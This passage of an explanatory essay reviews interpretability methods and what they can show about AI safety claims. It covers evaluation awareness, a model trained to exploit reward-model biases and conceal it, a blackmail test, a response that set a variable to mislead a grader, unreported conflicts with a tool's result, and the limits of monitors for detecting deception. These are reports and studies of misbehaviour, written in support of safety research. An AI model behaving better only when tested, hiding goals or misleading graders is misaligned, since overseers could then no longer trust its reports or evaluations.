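The model had 67 million parameters and four layers, and the researchers trained it on ordinary text. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and each token needed 205 on average.

VPD seems to avoid splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half the original to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In transcoders trained on the same model, the number in use rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A stable number doesn't prove that the subcomponents are the right ones, but it means that the chosen size matters little, whereas it strongly affects what an SAE or transcoder finds.

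It also found structure that spans several of the units engineers designed. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and researchers have usually studied them one at a time. In this model, a pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. Studying each head separately would have split this one mechanism into several.

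The description was much less accurate when it used only the important parts. With every subcomponent on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute, but with only those of nonzero importance on, this fell to 12%. A more basic problem was that the adversary found combinations of "unimportant" parts that had a very large effect on the output. It raised the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and to 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output had almost nothing in common with the original's.

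Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many parts that the model barely uses. But they can't say how much resistance is enough, so the test meant to establish the method's faithfulness has no clear pass mark.

They also tried the decomposition as a practical tool. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the emoticons with less effect on other text. The researchers had chosen this task because it looked suitable for VPD, and LoRA still did better, so VPD isn't yet competitive by the pragmatic standard.

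### Fewer assumptions, or different ones?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD assumes less than dictionaries do, because every part it finds is a piece of the original weights. This is an advantage because a transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces, so it can carry out calculations that the layer couldn't.

VPD still requires sparsity, but in the weights that a network uses on each input instead of in the contents of its activations. It assumes that the network uses only a few of its parts at a time, that each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and that parts used less often are simpler. The researchers call these choices proxies and say they have no reason to think them optimal.

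*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) deals with the remaining freedom by tying each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. The method runs on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than the one VPD decomposed. But it relies on decomposing activations as well, which brings back the assumptions that parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid.

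In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) would instead ask why training produces a model's computation, since studying the finished model can show only what it computes. They want a science that can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to give the desired result. They describe research in which the broad mechanisms stayed consistent between training checkpoints and model sizes while the specific neurons varied. If that pattern holds, the natural unit may be a mechanism that training tends to produce, which need not be tied to any particular weights. Their proposal is still mostly a research programme and doesn't yet offer a way to list a model's parts.

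### Training a model with few connections

Another option is to train models that are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix, until as few as one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

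The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task while everything else was frozen at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

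The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. The first indicates a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the answer.

A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more demanding test. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. If the model works this way, it should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, even with all its other components in place. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a small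 circuit alone, because the researchers used their description of the circuit to predict a failure that they hadn't used to find it.

Not every circuit has passed such a test. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the main results and reported evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. The method doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the search keeps whichever components do the task well once everything else is frozen, and those components might do it differently when the whole model is running. A component may also have one job in the chosen task and a different one elsewhere, so *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tries to explain single weights across all the training data.

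Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them ever to match the best models. One commenter estimated that they are 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, which Gao considers pessimistic because the team had hardly tried to make the method fast. The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that he accepts the drawback of having to train new models because doing so guarantees that the interactions between components really are sparse.

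In a weight-sparse model, sparsity is a property of the network, not just an assumption of the tool. This makes descriptions of that network more trustworthy, but it helps less with describing networks trained without the constraint. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside "bridges" that translate a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They describe the results as preliminary and note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder, so a description of the dense model again depends on whether a sparse translation is faithful.

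### Building named concepts into a model

The company Guide Labs goes further and gives the model a list of concepts before training starts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used an automated system to compile more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with a layer of these concepts just before its final step. The model's score for each possible output token is

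score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

In an invented example, "bank" scores 6, with 3 from "finance", 1 from "law" and 2 from the residual, which covers everything the named concepts don't. Removing "finance" at this layer lowers the score by exactly 3, because the model calculates the score by adding these numbers. Removing an SAE latent isn't guaranteed to have such a predictable effect, because the model doesn't have to use the SAE's description of its activations.

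Steerling-8B also learned by filling in hidden tokens, so researchers can hide a word to see how much it matters without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The same test on other models often does give them unfamiliar input.

The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller-scale experiments, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with compute. Larger models predicted the concepts better and relied on them for more of their output. These results count against the common belief that making models interpretable must hurt performance more as they scale. Because training rewarded the models for using these concepts, the results don't show that large networks use them naturally.

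The labels can also be wrong in a new way, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would still be exact, but anyone relying on the label would misunderstand what the model was using.

Most of the computation also happens before the concept layer. If a customs network had such a layer, the layer might show that a decision depended on "international shipping", but not whether the network had worked out the country or memorised a decision for each city. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Every training run uses the same list of concepts, so explanations from different runs are easy to compare, but two models could reach the same concepts through different computations.

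## Which safety claims can these tools support?

AI companies already use evidence from a model's internals when they assess it before release. The same latent or text description can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all, so whether the evidence is good enough depends on the claim.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company worries that its model recognises safety tests and behaves better during them. Its interpretability team could make any of four claims, each of which could be wrong for a different reason: that the model recognises tests, that it doesn't, that it behaves well because it recognises them, or that a monitor will detect if a later version starts recognising them.

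| Claim | Main threat | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The property is present | Invention | The tool reports a suspicion that the model doesn't have |
| The property is absent | Omission | The model has the suspicion, but the tool misses it |
| The property causes the behaviour | Substitution | The tool's account reaches the same behaviour by a different route |
| A monitor will catch the property later | Substitution | The monitor tracks something that merely accompanied the property in its training examples |

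The hardest safety claim to support with these tools is that a model lacks some property. One well-checked example can show that a property is present, but a claim of absence has to account for everything the model might represent, including things nobody thought to look for. When a tool finds nothing, the result also looks the same whether the property is absent or the tool missed it.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the tool detects the property when it is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A tool detects hidden goals 70% of the time and gives a false alarm for 5% of models without one. After an alarm, the chance of a hidden goal rises to about 61%. After a clean result, it falls to

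(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

If the tool detected 99% of hidden goals, a clean result would lower the chance that the model has one to about 0.1%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for hidden goals they gave a model themselves, but not for goals that arose by accident and that nobody has found.

These tools are likely to miss some things. A dictionary may have no latent for a rare concept, as with the London boroughs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that text readers may also miss information that a model can't put into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to state its own trigger.

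### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, details the steering experiment that DeepMind's team cited as a practical success. Anthropic wanted to know how much the model's good behaviour depended on evaluation awareness, its recognition that it was being tested.

Anthropic trained an SAE on a model partway through its later training, then looked for latents that had become more active by the end. It measured this on "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety were among those whose activity increased most. In one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so these latents can't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about tests.

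Anthropic used judgement in choosing these four latents, which people had labelled by hand. The lists of latents that increased most also include ones for colons in data files and for JavaScript code, and in scenarios about financial crime, the top latent was labelled as sexual roleplay. At this stage, the researchers could use the latents to form a reasonable hypothesis to test.

The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots. The unmodified model mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took the misaligned action. The researchers then suppressed one direction at a time. Ten of the directions came from latents and four from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some also produced misaligned actions, usually in 5%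 of cases or fewer and at most in 8 or 9%. When the researchers suppressed ten random latents by the same amount, mentions of tests fell less and the model took no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

The earlier worry that a direction might represent more than tests is harder to dismiss. The latent for fake or suspicious content makes words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might also make the model worse at noticing fraud. In one transcript, however, Sonnet 4.5 still recognised wrongdoing with the latent suppressed. It used user data marked "do not use" while stating that this broke the rules. Suppressing a direction from the prompt pairs, derived specifically from a contrast between a test and an ordinary conversation, also turned a good response into a bad one.

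Anthropic also checked whether these latents mattered without intervention. It took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that openly mentioned a test. Among the rest, the latents' activity predicted which responses would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour on them. This need not involve a plan to deceive, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, as Anthropic points out. Even with directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases.

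Another method gave support without using a dictionary. It exaggerates the difference between a new model's scores for each possible next token and an older model's:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

When α was 1, the responses mentioned tests more often and sometimes earlier. The method would not share an SAE's errors, but it shows only that training made the model more likely to mention tests.

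In similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to suppress the same directions when real users attempt misuse. If refusals fell there too, that would support the second explanation.

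### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

Sonnet 4.5's suspicions usually appeared in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unstated suspicions in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the response, and the NLA described the activation at each one. A language model then checked the descriptions and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

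With 50 chances per transcript, even rare mistakes add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

The team therefore tested the method on 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and the team took this 4% as a rough noise level.

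The readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its output. Explicit mentions exceeded 5% on only one evaluation. These results suggest that reading a model's output misses a good deal of evaluation awareness, though the 5% cut-off is not very reliable. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

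Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers ran three checks on whether the readings rise and fall when they should:

- Readings were higher on evaluations than on ordinary use, although some ordinary transcripts also triggered them.
- On six evaluations, steering Opus towards a direction for being in a test raised the readings, and steering away lowered them.
- On eleven evaluations, Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same every time, but several of the differences were within the noise.

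These checks make it unlikely that the NLA mentions tests at random, but they are weaker evidence that Opus itself suspects a test. A verbaliser can add its own inferences, so it might conclude from an activation about exam-style chemistry that the text comes from a benchmark, even if Opus hadn't. Such a verbaliser would still give lower readings for the realistic prompts. The steering check shows that the NLA can detect a direction for tests when researchers add it, but not how often Opus uses that direction without steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbaliser is less able to make extra inferences because it sees one activation instead of the whole conversation.

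The blackmail test showed the opposite error. Across all its transcripts, the NLA's readings showed less awareness of being tested than Opus expressed openly. In the test, Opus learns that an engineer is going to retire it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether Opus threatens to reveal the affair. In one transcript, however, Opus declined to blackmail the engineer without mentioning a test, while the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

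Random sampling explains part of the shortfall. If the model's remark about a test takes up 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. However, the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to Opus's written suspicions didn't mention a test either. A low reading therefore can't establish that a model is unaware of a test. The researchers recommend using the readings to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

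### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can create the missing ground truth for a hidden goal by training one into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit a reward model, which scores responses during training. Haiku first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study describing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes or avoid telling people to see a doctor.

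The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model and, depending on the run, could also use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model biases, not just list the model's strange habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two researchers had adjusted until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports.

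Agents with an NLA could find the cause without any training data. They typically noticed an odd habit in a response, read the NLA's descriptions of that response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

It gave no advantage to agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. These agents often ran a plain text search for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search everything, which tended to assume the problem came from later training and looked there. However, an outside auditor may not have access to a company's training data.

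SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose data lacked the invented documents. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Reward-model bias is rare in ordinary text, and SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. An SAE trained on the model's own data can learn the concept, but may then be little more than a complicated way to search that data.

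The NLA's verbaliser was a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned from the invented documents. The researchers think that NLA training drew out this knowledge. This gave the NLA an advantage, but it makes its success harder to interpret, because the phrase "reward model biases" could have come from the activation or from what the verbaliser had already learned. The source makes no difference to an auditor looking for the cause, but it matters to anyone who claims that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote a recipe. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish these sources.

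The result also depended on the layer. Output from an NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Output from NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the idea behind them, so an auditor who had used only the later layer would have missed the explanation for those biases.

### From a symptom to its cause

Internal evidence has also helped explain a problem that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's text kept referring to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in four other languages, and the NLA's text rarely referred to any language except the one the model eventually used.

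They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanation is convincing because it led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the NLA. Showing that these examples caused all of the switching would require retraining the model without them.

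In another case, Opus had to use a deliberately broken tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this interpretation. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and the early answer had a stronger influence than the tool's.

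The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. There is good evidence that the model did a calculation in advance, because two very different tools detected it. The conclusion that it had no plan to deceive relies on the fact that the NLA's text didn't mention deception at earlier tokens, and the blackmail test shows that this kind of absence is weak evidence.

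### A latent that predicted misbehaviour

Dictionaries have done better when the concept behind a problem is common in ordinary text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated requests. They used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after this training. One latent, which they named "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. In ordinary text, it responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

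Adding the latent's direction to the original model made it misbehave, and subtracting the direction from the retrained models made them behave better. The latent's activity also predicted which retrained models would misbehave. These results are much stronger evidence of causation than a readable label would be. Villains, unlike the fictitious Oxford study, appear often in ordinary writing, which probably helps explain why the SAE had a suitable latent.

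The latent would be a useful warning sign for this kind of failure, but other kinds might not activate it. For example, a model can put chocolate in recipes to please a reward model without resembling a villain. Probes for deception might also miss other kinds of failure. Still, Neel Nanda of DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

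Compute also limits which tools can serve as monitors. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. They consider this impractical for much longer transcripts and for continuous use in training, whereas probes and SAEs might need little enough compute to be practical.

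### What the 2026 system cards rely on

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use internal evidence mostly to show that something is present. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit in which an NLA was applied to a response that used a macro after the instructions had forbidden macros. The response's code also set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's text described this as a way to mislead a grader, an aim the model never mentioned in its output. The code itself gives some support to the NLA's account. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

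Evaluation awareness is now measured regularly. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings on Mythos Preview, internal evidence suggested that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. It said this had only modest effects on behaviour so far, but that the trend deserved close attention.

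For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the reported share was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 29%, because the newer measure covers more than private suspicion. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count towards the 43%. A score in that range means the tools' readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

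The score therefore combines a claim that awareness is present with a claim about what it caused. A judge can find a plausible connection in a transcript, but only a comparison can show whether the model would have chosen differently without the suspicion. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way in real use. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had problems, but they did at least estimate an effect.

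Anthropic doesn't base its overall judgement of risk mainly on reading activations. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk remained low for the November models. That conclusion would be hard to defend with clean internal readings alone, because they can miss so much.

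### Can interpretability become reliable enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability will eventually support much stronger claims. He compares the aim to a medical scan with a high probability of finding problems such as deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about a model that might be deceiving people, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists.

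As a sign of progress, he cites an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden problem and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But by his account, Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features would cover at most 3% of the model's concepts.

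In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda agrees that a sophisticated model could fake good behaviour, and says he used to believe interpretability was the answer. He now thinks critics of behavioural tests are applying a double standard, because interpretability has equally deep problems. On proving that a model contains no deception, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He doubts anyone can say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

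Nanda and Amodei differ more in tone than in substance. Nanda first wrote his post to refute the idea that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, then added a note that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly go that far. They also use different standards. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he is thinking mainly of superintelligent systems. A scan that found 80% of problems would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard.

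Amodei expects the field's current path to lead to a dependable scan, while Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to become highly reliable without a breakthrough. Nanda makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research, which he says he can't predict. That future looks closer now than it did in 2025. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. But faster research in general may not make claims of absence easier to support.

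Readers who replied to Nanda's post suggested ways around the need for completeness. One proposed running only the part of the model that researchers understand. Nanda answered that an SAE's reconstruction could still carry a lot that nobody understands, in the exact strengths of its latents or in latents whose labels aren't quite accurate. Another reader argued that it would be enough to know whether deception was rising or falling from one model to the next. This more modest claim suits tools such as NLAs, which are better at comparisons than at absolute levels. But the comparison is reliable only if the tool misses about the same share of cases in each model. If a new model's deception were harder to detect, deception could appear to fall even though it had risen.

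Nanda advises combining many imperfect safeguards, such as reading a model's written reasoning, asking many copies of it the same question and setting traps for it, with interpretability as one more source of evidence. Barez and colleagues also treat interpretability as one method among many, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks.

### Making a claim harder to explain away

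Combining tools helps most when they fail in different ways. If two tools each miss 30% of problems, together they miss 9% if their failures are unrelated and 30% if they fail on the same problems. The NLA and the attribution graph in the arithmetic case make a fairly good pair, because only the NLA can produce a made-up explanation and only the graph depends on a dictionary. Evaluators from a single model family are less independent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about that model's assessment, where evaluators might agree because they share assumptions. The concern also applies to the NLA research, where Claude models wrote the warm-up descriptions, carried out the audit and graded the results.

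Interventions are more convincing when researchers fix their strength in advance. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent. This is a sensible way to test whether an effect exists, but it makes the highest figure, 8 to 9%, a poor estimate of how often awareness normally prevents misbehaviour. Reporting the effect at every strength, alongside the effects of random directions at the same strengths, would give a better estimate.

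Planting problems is the only direct way to measure how often a tool misses them, but a strong claim requires many planted problems. If a tool found all of 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. It would have to find all of about 3,000 to support a rate of 99.9%. The planted problems also have to resemble natural ones. The model that exploited reward models was trained on documents that named and explained its motive, which gave the NLA a ready-made phrase for it. A motive that arose by accident in training might have no such phrase.

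Predictions about new cases avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can check them without knowing a model's true beliefs. The NLA's text about Russian speakers led researchers to expect a particular fault in the training data before they had seen it. A company could test claims about evaluation awareness in a similar way. Before release, it could use its internal readings to predict which tasks the model will handle worse in real use than in testing, write the predictions down, and compare them with what happens after release.
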